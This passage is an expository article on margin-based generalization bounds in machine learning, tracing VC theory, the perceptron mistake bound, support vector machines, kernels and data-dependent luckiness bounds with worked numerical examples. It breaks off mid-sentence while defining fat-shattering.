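# Margin-based generalization bounds, from Vapnik and Chervonenkis to boosting

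## What is a margin, and why should it bear on overfitting?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm chooses the rule using training examples, whose labels are already known, but the rule is useful only if it also works on new inputs. The margin of an example measures how clearly the classifier gets it right. When a straight line separates two groups of points, a point's margin is its distance from the line. When a committee of simple rules votes on the label, the margin is the size of the majority. A margin-based generalization bound is a theorem that uses the margins of the training examples to limit the error rate to expect on new ones.

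Vladimir Vapnik, Aleksandr Lerner and Alexey Chervonenkis studied separating lines with wide margins in the Soviet Union in 1963 and 1964. The idea reached a much larger audience in 1998 through boosting, a method that combines many weak rules by vote. Boosting often keeps improving on new data after it stops making mistakes on the training data. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) used margins to explain why.

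### The learning problem

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, usually a list of numbers, and y is its label, +1 or −1. In the standard setting, which Hardt and Recht (2021) lay out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, the training sample consists of n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The goal is a low test error, but the learner can compute only the training error.

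Training error and test error can differ greatly. A lookup table that stores every training example with its label, and answers +1 to everything else, has zero training error but may do no better than chance on new inputs. This is overfitting, in which the test error rises, or stays well above the training error, because the classifier has fitted accidents of the sample. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the test error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, where δ is a small number, such as 0.05, that the user picks.

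### Counting classifiers

Suppose first that someone fixes a single classifier before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average of n independent zeros and ones whose expected value is exactly the test error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

P(test error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

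A learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the data, which invalidates this calculation. Suppose a million classifiers each label every input by tossing a coin. On a sample of 20 examples, each has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 right, so about one of the million will probably do so. Its test error is still one half. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier fixed before the sample is drawn, but the learner chose this one because it did well on the sample.

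The remedy is to ask for a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. Let H be the set of classifiers from which the algorithm chooses, and let |H| be their number. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the probability that any classifier in H has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every classifier in H simultaneously,

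test error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The inequality holds for every member of H, so it holds for the one the algorithm picks, however it picks. Sutherland (2022), in the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, calls this approach a little "brute force" and adds that a lot of the theory relies on it.

With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithms add up to 16.8 and the gap is at most 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The bound would be 1.2 points for a single classifier and 3.9 for a trillion. It is also close to the true gap in the bad case that motivated it. Among a million classifiers that guess by coin toss, the luckiest will have a training error of roughly 47.6%, which is 2.4 points below its test error. If the chosen classifier makes no training mistakes, a similar calculation gives a much smaller bound, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which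 is 0.0017 here.

Real classes can be so large that the bound is useless even though it depends only on the logarithm of their size. A classifier with 1,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, of 32 bits each belongs to a class of 2^32,000 members. The logarithm of that is about 22,180, and the bound on the gap comes to 1.05. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. This is partly because the union bound treats every classifier as a separate risk, although two classifiers that differ only in the last bit of one parameter will almost always be right or wrong on the same examples.

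### The VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, removed the waste by counting the different labelings that a class can produce on n points, instead of the classifiers in it. There are infinitely many straight lines in the plane, but they can split a given set of n points in only finitely many ways, and two lines that split the points identically have the same training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the number of labelings either doubles with every added point forever or grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In the second case, the exponential decay in Hoeffding's inequality eventually outweighs this growth.

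The turning point is now called the VC dimension, after its two inventors. It is the size d of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane have d = 3: they can produce all eight labelings of the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. One common form of the resulting bound, which Sutherland derives for n ≥ d, is

test error ≤ training error + √( (2d/n)(ln(n/d) + 1) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

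For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.14 when d = 10, 0.35 when d = 100 and 0.82 when d = 1,000. Above about d = 1,800, the bound exceeds 1, which is no restriction because the gap can never be larger than 1.

For many families of classifiers, d grows with the number of parameters. Hyperplanes, which generalize lines to higher dimensions, show why. In a space with N coordinates, a hyperplane through the origin assigns a weight to each coordinate. For the N points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others, setting the i-th weight to +1 or −1 gives the i-th point the desired label. Each extra weight therefore lets the class label one more point arbitrarily. The VC dimension is exactly N, or N + 1 if the hyperplane need not pass through the origin.

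This is a difficulty for methods that use many parameters. In a problem that Schapire and colleagues call typical, there are 10,000 examples of 100 measurements each, which the method expands into a million derived features. Hyperplanes in that space have a VC dimension of about a million, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Many of these hyperplanes will separate the training data perfectly, and only some of those will generalize, but the VC bound allows the same gap for all of them because it depends only on the class. Distinguishing them requires a quantity measured on the particular classifier and data, and the margin is a candidate.

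### The margin of a point

A hyperplane classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b an offset, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The linear margin of an example is

γ = y (w·x + b) / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The division turns the score into a distance, and the factor y makes that distance positive for a correct answer and negative for a mistake. Take the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 in the plane, for which ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5.

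| Point | Label | Score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 | Linear margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 6) | +1 | 20 | 4 |
| B = (2, 2) | +1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C = (0, 0) | −1 | −10 | 2 |
| D = (1, 3) | −1 | 5 | −1 |

The line classifies A, B and C correctly, though B only barely, and puts D on the wrong side. The training error is 1/4 and the minimum margin is −1.

The score alone is not a good measure of clarity because it depends on the scale of the weights. The equation 30x₁ + 40x₂ = 100 describes the same line and gives every point the same label, but it raises B's score from 4 to 40. Hardt and Recht note that, in general, one could reach any margin by scaling up the weights if the norm were left out. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ cancels the factor of ten and leaves B at 0.8.

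The margin still depends on the arbitrary scale of the inputs. Recording the coordinates in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies every margin by ten but doesn't make the inputs easier to classify. Bounds for hyperplanes therefore depend on the margin γ only through the ratio R/γ, where R is the radius of a ball that contains all the inputs. Changing the units doesn't change this ratio.

### The margin of a vote

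A voting classifier combines simple rules, called base classifiers, that each answer +1 or −1. It gives weights to some of the base classifiers in a set H and returns the answer with more total weight. The vote margin of an example is the share of the total weight that votes for the correct label minus the share that votes against it. Suppose five base classifiers have shares of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. If the first, second and fourth are right about an example, its margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If only the first two are right, the margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the voting classifier is correct even though three of the five base classifiers are wrong. If only the second and third are right, the margin is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and the voting classifier is narrowly wrong. The margin ranges from −1, when every vote is wrong, to 1, when every vote is right.

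As a formula, with weights α₁, …, α_T and base classifiers h₁, …, h_T, the vote margin is

y (α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (|α₁| + … + |α_T|)

The vote margin has the same form as the linear margin, with the votes ±1 in place of the coordinates of x and the sum of the absolute weights in place of the Euclidean norm. As before, the division keeps the margin unchanged when all five weights are multiplied by ten, which changes no decision. In the lecture slides *Boosting*, Mohri compares the two formulas and points out that the vote margin is also a distance to a hyperplane, if the distance between two points is defined as the largest difference in any coordinate. In the example with margin 0.20, shifting every voter's output by 0.20 towards the wrong answer would produce a tie.

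A list of a thousand votes of ±1 has Euclidean length √1000, about 32, a length that grows with the number of voters, while its largest coordinate stays at 1. So vote margins, which use the largest coordinate as the norm, need no radius R. Schapire and colleagues suggest that this norm suits problems where all the coordinates have a similar range, and that the Euclidean norm suits problems where the input vectors are short.

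For either kind of margin, the margin loss at a threshold is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most that threshold. At threshold 0 it is the training error, if ties count as mistakes. For the four points in the plane it is 1/4 at threshold 0, 1/2 at threshold 1 and 3/4 at threshold 3. Margin bounds generally limit the test error by the margin loss at some threshold plus a term that shrinks as n and the threshold grow. Raising the threshold can increase the margin loss but shrinks the other term, so the bound is useful when most training examples have margins above a high threshold. Margin bounds measure the richness of a class with the VC dimension of H or finer tools such as the fat-shattering dimension and Rademacher complexity.

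The symbols keep these meanings from here on:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training examples |
| δ | probability that the bound fails |
| H | set of classifiers to choose from; for votes, the set of base classifiers |
| R | radius of a ball that contains all inputs |
| γ | linear margin |
| θ | threshold on the vote margin |
| β | advantage of a base classifier: its weighted error is ½ − β |

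The weighted error in the last row counts some examples more heavily than others, as boosting does when it trains each new base classifier. A base classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 has β = 0.1.

### Room to spare

A decision with a large margin stays the same when the classifier changes slightly. A line, for example, can tilt a little without crossing points far from it. In a vote, changing the shares by a total of t moves any margin by at most t. Suppose we replace the committee of five with its first three members, each with a share of one third. The shares change by 0.43 in total, so every example with a margin above 0.43 must keep its label, while the example misclassified at −0.10 does change sides. If most examples have large margins, the smaller committee is correct on nearly the same examples as the original. There are also relatively few such committees. A set H of a million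 base classifiers yields at most 10^18 votes among three equal members, and the bound for finite classes adds only 4.7 percentage points for that many at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, whereas the number of possible weighted votes is infinite. Schapire and colleagues describe this as an indirect return to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust, because the classifier need not be simple as long as it is close to one that is.

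The sketch has two gaps. It refers to most examples, but the learner can measure margins only on the training examples. The committee of five was also an easy case, because no three-member committee closely approximates a thousand voters with equal weights.

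## How did large margins enter the theory of linear classifiers?

Maximizing the margin began as a rule for choosing one separating direction among many, at first without any guarantee about new examples. In 1962 Vladimir Vapnik, a new doctoral student, and Alexey Chervonenkis, an engineer, began working together in Aleksandr Lerner's laboratory at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. According to Gammerman and Vovk's *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (2015), the institute's director liked his laboratories to compete, and he let Lerner's group take up pattern recognition as a rival to Mark Aizerman's group, which had started first. Aizerman's group later contributed two ideas to the theory of large margins.

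### The generalized portrait

Vapnik and Lerner published the method in 1963. They represented each object as a point on a sphere of radius 1 and looked for a direction φ, the "generalized portrait" of a class, whose scalar product with every member of the class is larger than with any non-member. The scalar product φ·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. When φ has length 1, φ·x is the length of the projection of x onto φ, with a minus sign if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Usually many directions meet this condition, and Vapnik and Lerner gave no precise rule for choosing one.

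Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964), in *On a Class of Perceptrons*, supplied the rule. Among the qualifying directions, take the one that makes the smallest projection of any class member as large as possible:

maximize c, subject to φ·x ≥ c for every member and φ·x ≤ c for every non-member

Suppose three members lie on the unit circle at angles of 0°, 20° and 60°, and a non-member lies at 180°. The best direction φ is 30°, midway between the outermost members, and the smallest projection of a member is cos 30°, about 0.87. Turning φ towards either outer member would reduce the projection of the other.

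Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the optimal vector is unique and that it is a weighted sum of a few examples, which they called extreme vectors and which are now called support vectors. These are the examples whose projection equals c. Members have positive weights in the sum, and non-members have negative ones. In the example, φ is 0.58 times the point at 0° plus 0.58 times the point at 60°. The point at 20° has weight zero, and deleting it would not change φ.

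The 1964 rule differs slightly from the modern one because it lets non-members lie right on the threshold. A variant that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1968 required the projections of non-members to stay below kc, for a constant k less than 1, which leaves an empty band between the classes. In 1973 they and their co-authors defined the optimal separating hyperplane, which lies as far as possible from both classes. According to Gammerman and Vovk, this hyperplane is the generalized portrait for one particular value of k.

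The solution also depends on the examples only through their scalar products. Finding the weights requires the table of products xᵢ·xⱼ, and classifying a new input x requires only its products with the extreme vectors, since φ·x is the weighted sum of those products. The method was formulated this way because the institute had only analogue computers and entering data was laborious. It was easiest to calculate the scalar products by hand and set them as resistances in a circuit. When digital computers arrived in 1964, this form of the method lost most of its appeal for decades.

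The 1964 paper contains no generalization bound. It shows how to find the optimal vector and describes a machine that stores each misclassified object, recomputes the portrait and discards the examples whose weight has fallen to zero. Training continues until errors are rare enough, but the paper does not bound the number of examples this takes. The guarantee Vapnik and Chervonenkis had at the time, in *A class of algorithms for pattern recognition learning* (1964), did not use margins. It applies the bound for a finite class and a classifier without training mistakes to hyperplanes on lists of zeros and ones. Such hyperplanes can split the 2^N possible inputs in at most about 2^(N²) ways, so the number of examples needed grows with the square of the dimension N. For 100 coordinates, a test error of 5% and δ = 0.05, roughly 130,000 examples are needed.

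### The perceptron's mistakes

The margin first appeared in a theorem about a different learning method, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. Introduced in 1957, the perceptron is a linear classifier that corrects its weights after each mistake. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote in their perceptron paper that earlier learning methods were not guaranteed to find suitable weights even if they existed, but Rosenblatt's method did have such a guarantee. In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, the written version of a talk from April 1962, Novikoff (1963) describes this guarantee as one of the most often re-proved results in the field and offers a proof meant to be the last.

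The perceptron starts with w = 0 and cycles through the examples until a full pass requires no correction. If y w·x is positive, the example is on the correct side and w stays the same. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces w with w + yx. Suppose that every input lies within distance R of the origin, and that some hyperplane through the origin separates the examples with a linear margin of at least γ. Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to that hyperplane for which y u·x ≥ γ on every example.

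Each correction adds y u·x, which is at least γ, to the product u·w. After k corrections, u·w is at least kγ, and because u has length 1, the length of w is also at least kγ.

Each correction also changes the squared length of w in a way that is easy to limit:

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y w·x + ‖x‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + R²

The middle term cannot be positive, because the algorithm corrects w only when y w·x ≤ 0. After k corrections, the squared length is at most kR². Putting the two limits together gives

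k²γ² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ kR², and therefore k ≤ R²/γ²

Each correction must move the weights at least a fixed distance in one direction but can lengthen them only a little, so there can be at most R²/γ² corrections. Novikoff stated only that the number of corrections is finite, because he allowed any starting weights and a positive threshold. With both set to zero, his inequalities give the explicit bound. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples or coordinates there are.

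The result reached Moscow in autumn 1963, when Aizerman gave a talk about it. Chervonenkis (2015), in *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, remembers the limit as D²/ρ², where D is the diameter of the set of points and ρ is the width of the gap between the classes. This is essentially the same ratio, since the gap is twice the largest margin and D is at most 2R. Aizerman's group then argued that about D²/ρ² examples are enough for good performance on a test. Their argument used neither the dimension nor a finite set of inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed both, but their result held however narrow the gap was. Vapnik and Chervonenkis concluded that the dimension and D²/ρ² were in some respects interchangeable, and that without further assumptions a good estimate required a limit on one or the other.

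### Leaving one example out

Novikoff's theorem counts mistakes during training. A short argument converts it into a bound on the test error. Draw n + 1 examples instead of n, and run the perceptron on all of them until it stops. At most R²/γ² of the examples ever caused a correction. Now remove one of the others and run the algorithm again on the remaining n, in the same order. Every step is the same as before, so the final weights are too, and they classify the removed example correctly. If we remove each of the n + 1 examples in turn, train on the rest and test on the one removed, at most R²/γ² of the tests can fail. The examples all come independently from the same distribution, so a removed example is as good a test as a fresh one:

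expected test error after n examples ≤ E[R²/γ²] / (n + 1)

Here E denotes the average over samples of n + 1 examples, and γ is the largest margin that a hyperplane through the origin achieves on such a sample. The argument assumes that such a hyperplane always exists.

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the expected test error is at most 1%, even in a million dimensions, where the VC bound is vacuous. But this bounds the average over samples, and some samples may produce much worse classifiers than others. An average of at most 1% guarantees only that the classifier from a single sample has test error below 20% with probability at least 95%.

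Chervonenkis found the corresponding argument for the generalized portrait in June 1966. Removing an example changes the portrait only if the example is a support vector, so the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n + 1. The number of support vectors needed never exceeds the dimension N, so the expected error is also at most N/(n + 1). This was his and Vapnik's first estimate for hyperplanes on continuous inputs. Vapnik advised against publishing the result because it was embarrassing to have overlooked something so simple, and it first appeared in their 1974 book on pattern recognition.

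Chervonenkis then extended the unpublished argument by replacing the single test example with a test sample as large as the training sample. Learning from n examples and testing on n new ones is equivalent to drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random. On 2n points, even an infinite class produces only finitely many labelings, so the earlier bound for finite classes applies. By his account, the count of labelings that underlies the VC dimension originated that same day.

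The two leave-one-out bounds can differ greatly. In *From Margin To Sparsity*, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson describe a distribution on two parallel lines inside a ball of radius 1, with one class on each line and a distance of √2 between them. Every training point is equally close to the best hyperplane, so all of them are support vectors, and a bound that counts them all is useless at any sample size. The margin is √2/2, which limits the perceptron to two mistakes. The 1974 bound avoids this problem by counting only "essential" support vectors, of which there are two here, but identifying them is a combinatorial task that Graepel and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

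### How many points can a wide margin label?

Leave-one-out arguments apply to particular algorithms, whereas VC theory covers every classifier in a class. To use VC theory, we need to know how many points hyperplanes can label in every possible way when each labeling must have a margin of at least γ. Hyperplanes through the origin can do this for N points in N dimensions if no margin is required, but the margin requirement limits the number of points d to at most R²/γ², whatever the dimension.

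To prove this, take d points within distance R of the origin and suppose that hyperplanes can produce every labeling with margin γ. For each choice of signs s₁, …, s_d there is then a vector w of length 1 with sᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ γ for every point. Adding up the d inequalities gives

w·(s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d) ≥ dγ

Since w has length 1, the signed sum of the points must have length at least dγ for every choice of signs.

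Now choose the signs by tossing a fair coin for each point. The squared length of the signed sum consists of the squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖² and the cross terms 2sᵢsⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ. Each cross term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero, and the average squared length is at most dR². Some choice of signs must do no worse than the average. For that choice,

d²γ² ≤ ‖s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d‖² ≤ dR², and therefore d ≤ R²/γ²

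The sum behaves like a random walk, which after d steps of length R is typically about R√d from its start. A margin of γ on every labeling would require the sum to be at least dγ from its start each time, which is impossible for large d because dγ then exceeds R√d.

This is the same inequality as in the perceptron proof, and it also follows from Novikoff's theorem. Suppose we show the perceptron the d points one at a time and label each point the opposite of its answer. The perceptron then makes d mistakes. By assumption, some hyperplane separates the points with margin γ under these labels, so Novikoff's theorem implies that d is at most R²/γ².

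For R = 1 and γ = 0.1 in a million dimensions, hyperplanes can label at most 100 points in every way, compared with a million without a margin requirement. The limit of 100 is reached by points that each have a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 elsewhere. If w is +0.1 or −0.1 in each of those 100 coordinates and 0 in all others, it has length 1, and choosing the signs gives any labeling with a margin of exactly 0.1. The same construction for all million such points has a margin of only 0.001. In general, the capacity is at most the smaller of N and R²/γ², which is N in low dimensions. This bound makes precise the trade-off that Chervonenkis noticed in 1963.

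Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, credit the 1974 book with the observation that wide margins can improve considerably on ordinary VC bounds. Vapnik developed it in his 1982 book *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, but stated the results for margins on the training and test examples taken together. If the margin holds on both sets, the argument with 2n points works with R²/γ² in place of the dimension. A learner can't verify this condition before seeing the test examples, which may fall inside the band that the training examples left empty.

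### Kernels

The method spread after Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in the United States, where he shared an office with Isabelle Guyon, who was working on margins from a different starting point. According to Guyon's *Data Mining History*, her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's 1960s algorithm during the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. It worked well for linear classifiers, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the input measurements as features. Guyon proposed a shortcut from the "potential function" method of Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik resisted at first because the three had been a rival team in Moscow, but Boser tried it.

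The shortcut works because the algorithm needs only scalar products. For example, an input x with two coordinates can be expanded into three features, x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². A hyperplane in the new space is a curve, such as an ellipse, in the old one. For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the expanded vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their scalar product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The original scalar product is 5, and squaring it also gives 25, without computing any new feature. A function that computes scalar products in an expanded space from the original inputs is called a kernel. The kernel (x·z + 1)^q corresponds to all products of up to q coordinates, and it takes hardly more work to compute than x·z, however many features there are.

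Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, put the pieces together. They fixed the scale of the weights by requiring a score of at least 1 in the correct direction on every training example:

minimize ‖w‖², subject to y (w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

The closest examples then have a score of exactly 1 or −1, so the margin is 1/‖w‖, and the shortest weight vector gives the widest margin. As in 1964, the solution is a weighted sum of support vectors. The problem can be rewritten so that the inputs appear only in scalar products, which a kernel then replaces. Boser and colleagues justified the method with the leave-one-out bound, because the number of support vectors can be far smaller than the number of features.

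### The soft margin

When an algorithm maximizes the smallest margin, a single mislabeled example near the boundary can move the hyperplane a long way. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, dealt with this by having a person review the support vectors whose removal would widen the margin most. On a set of digit images from real mail, removing the meaningless and mislabeled images cut the test error of linear classifiers from 15.2% to 10.5%.

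Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, built a tolerance for such examples into the method. Each training example gets a slack ξ ≥ 0, the amount by which its score may fall short of 1:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C·F(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The constant C controls the penalty on slack, and F is an increasing convex function, which was the square in Cortes and Vapnik's experiments. An example with ξ between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and one with ξ above 1 is a training error. Cortes and Vapnik would have preferred to minimize the number of errors, but that problem is computationally intractable in general. Using the sum of the slacks instead makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is global. The support vectors now include every example with positive slack. Examples that are not support vectors still have weight zero and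 can be removed without moving the hyperplane, so the leave-one-out argument still applies.

The support vector machine combines the maximum margin, kernels and slack, and was one of the most widely used classifiers of the following decade.

### The digit experiments

Cortes and Vapnik tested support-vector networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, using 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images, each 16 by 16 pixels. They trained ten classifiers, one to separate each digit from all the others, and assigned every test image to the digit with the highest score. They changed only the degree of the polynomial kernel between the main runs.

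| Degree | Feature dimension | Support vectors per classifier (mean) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | about 10⁶ | 148 | 4.4% |
| 4 | about 10⁹ | 165 | 4.3% |
| 5 | about 10¹² | 175 | 4.3% |
| 6 | about 10¹⁴ | 185 | 4.2% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

From degree 3 to degree 7, the number of features rises ten-billion-fold, but the number of support vectors rises by only 28% and the test error hardly changes. A theory that counts parameters would predict severe overfitting. For comparison, the error rate on these images was 2.5% for people, 16% to 17% for decision trees, and 5.1% for a five-layer neural network designed for the task. The number of support vectors is high at degree 1 because no hyperplane separates the training images, which Cortes and Vapnik had centered, straightened and smoothed. Each linear classifier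 made 34 training errors on average, and the count of 200 support vectors includes the examples with positive slack.

The support-vector bound applies to each of the ten classifiers separately. Cortes and Vapnik used the observed number of support vectors instead of the expected number, which the theorem doesn't strictly allow, and obtained an error bound of at most 3% for every classifier. Each classifier's actual test error was at most 1.5%.

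A second experiment used 60,000 training and 10,000 test images from the US standards institute NIST, with a kernel of degree 4 and no preprocessing. The ten classifiers had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors, so the bound was between 1.6% and 4.6%. Their test errors were between 0.14% and 0.63%, so the bound held but was about six to twelve times too high. Together, the ten classifiers misread 1.1% of the digits. The organizers of the benchmark found this remarkable because the method used no knowledge of image geometry. It would have done as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every image.

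These results are strong evidence that the number of features does not control the test error. They are weaker evidence that the margin does, because Cortes and Vapnik reported support vectors rather than margins. In 2000, Graepel and colleagues compared the same NIST classifiers with perceptrons that used the same kind of kernel. For every digit, the perceptron relied on fewer examples than the support vector machine (740 versus 1,379 for the digit 0). The test errors were nearly equal, with the support vector machine slightly better on five digits and worse on one.

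The smaller number matters because it gives a better guarantee, this time with high probability instead of on average. If d of the n examples determine a classifier that is correct on all the others, there are at most "n choose d" such classifiers for a given d. The bound for finite classes then gives

test error ≤ ( ln(n choose d) + ln n + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − d)

where the term ln n pays for not knowing d in advance. With δ = 0.05 this comes to 6.7% for the perceptron on the digit 0 and 11.2% for the support vector machine. Both numbers are far above the measured error of 0.2%. Still, the better guarantee belongs to the algorithm that makes no attempt to maximize the margin, although it is the existence of a wide-margin hyperplane that limits how many examples the perceptron can use.

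### A class that depends on the data

In 1995 the capacity argument seemed the natural explanation for the digit results. Cortes and Vapnik noted that limiting the length of w can reduce the VC dimension of a set of hyperplanes. On this view, minimizing ‖w‖² without training errors gives the smallest VC bound.

VC theory, however, requires the class to be fixed before the sample is drawn, and the margin depends on both the hyperplane and the sample. The set of hyperplanes with a margin of at least 0.1 on the training examples therefore changes with the sample. The set of hyperplanes with short weight vectors can be fixed in advance, but if the offset b is free, it contains every hyperplane, because w and b can shrink together without changing any label. Its VC dimension is therefore N + 1. The length of w measures the margin only once the scale is set by requiring the training examples to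 have scores of at least 1.

Deciding in advance to accept only margins above 0.1 would not solve the problem. A hyperplane can clear every training example by 0.1 and still pass very close to many test examples, and the limit of 100 points applies only to points that it clears by 0.1. According to Hush and Scovel, the idea that a wide margin controls generalization provided much of the motivation for support vector machines, but they date the rigorous bounds to 1998, when Peter Bartlett and, separately, John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved them. Shawe-Taylor's group did so by letting the hierarchy of classes depend on the data.

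## When can a margin measured on the training data support a guarantee?

Learners rarely know in advance how rich a class of classifiers they need. In 1982 Vapnik described structural risk minimization, a method for using the data to choose among several classes. It works only if the learner lists the classes before seeing the data, a condition that Shawe-Taylor's group had to loosen.

### Structural risk minimization

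The learner arranges the candidate classifiers in nested classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each containing the one before, and divides the failure probability δ among them. For example, the bound for the k-th class may fail with probability at most δ/(k(k+1)). These shares add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can therefore pick, from any class, the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and allowed gap.

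Suppose there are 10,000 examples with 1,000 measurements each, and an expert has ranked the measurements by likely usefulness. Let H₁ contain the hyperplanes through the origin that use the first 10 measurements, H₂ those that use the first 100, and H₃ those that use them all. With δ = 0.05 split equally among the three classes, the VC bound gives the following results for invented training errors.

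| Measurements used | Lowest training error | Bound on the gap | Bound on the test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The learner picks the hyperplane with 100 measurements, although a richer class fits the sample perfectly. Splitting δ three ways adds only 0.002 to each bound.

The bounds hold for any order of classes that the learner fixes before seeing the training data. An order that puts odd classifiers first is also valid, but it gives poor bounds if those classifiers fit badly. Sterkenburg (2025) argues that simple classes should come first because trading fit against simplicity in this way is a good way for the learner to achieve its goals.

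A hierarchy of hyperplanes ordered by observed margin is not fixed in advance, because which hyperplanes belong to which class depends on the sample. Defining classes after seeing the sample can make a bound badly wrong. For example, if the lookup table built from the sample is put in a class of its own, that class has one member, which makes no training errors. With 10,000 examples, the bound for a single classifier would then put the table's test error at 1.2% or less, although its actual test error may be 50%.

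For this reason, Herbrich and Graepel write in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, the success of support vector machines remained "somewhat obscure" for some years. There was also a practical reason to want classes that depend on the data. Structural risk minimization normally uses penalties that hold for every distribution, and *Model Selection and Error Estimation* points out that these may be too conservative for the distribution at hand.

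### Luckiness

In *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998, first version presented at a conference in 1996), Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues gave conditions under which the data may determine the hierarchy. They used a luckiness function, which assigns a number to each pair of a hypothesis and a sample. The learner chooses the function in advance, but its ranking of hypotheses depends on the sample.

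Not every ranking is safe, as the lookup table shows. Suppose we draw two samples of n examples and look only at the first. The luckiness of a hypothesis on that sample must limit, with high probability, the number of ways that hypotheses at least as lucky can label both samples together. If it does, that number can replace |H| in the bound for a finite class.

One of the four luckiness functions in the paper is based on the VC dimension measured on the sample. Suppose the inputs have a million coordinates, but all 10,000 training inputs lie in the same 20-dimensional subspace. Hyperplanes through the origin can label at most 20 of these inputs in every possible way. Nearly all new inputs will lie in the subspace too, since otherwise the sample would probably have contained some exceptions. The sample's simplicity is a matter of luck, but it carries over to new data, unlike a lookup table's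 perfect record on its own sample.

The margin also carries over in this sense. If a hyperplane through the origin clears all n training examples by γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ (2/n) ( (64R²/γ²) log₂(enγ²/8R²) log₂(32n) + log₂(2n/δ) )

provided that γ² is greater than 32R²/n. The dimension does not appear, and the learner can read γ off the training data. For R = 1, γ = 0.5 and a million examples, the bound is 0.21.

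Real margins are usually much smaller. For the NIST digits in the previous section, Graepel and colleagues put R²/γ² at about 600. The margin formula would then need more than 410 million examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 11.2%, the bound that the support-vector count gave for the digit 0 with 60,000 examples. With 60,000 examples, the margin formula gives a bound of 136, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

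Herbrich and Graepel also quote a 1997 report in which Shawe-Taylor and Williamson concede that a Bayesian might call luckiness "just a complicated way of encoding a prior". A prior is a distribution of belief over hypotheses before the data arrive. Choosing the margin as the measure of luck does express a belief that wide-margin hyperplanes will fit the data. If that belief is wrong, the bound is large but still valid.

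### Shattering with room to spare

A second route to a guarantee leaves the class alone and changes how to measure its richness. It uses the fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire had introduced a few years earlier for functions with real-valued outputs. A class shatters the points x₁, …, x_d at scale γ if there are levels r₁, …, r_d such that, for every choice of signs s₁, …, s_d, some function f in the class satisfies

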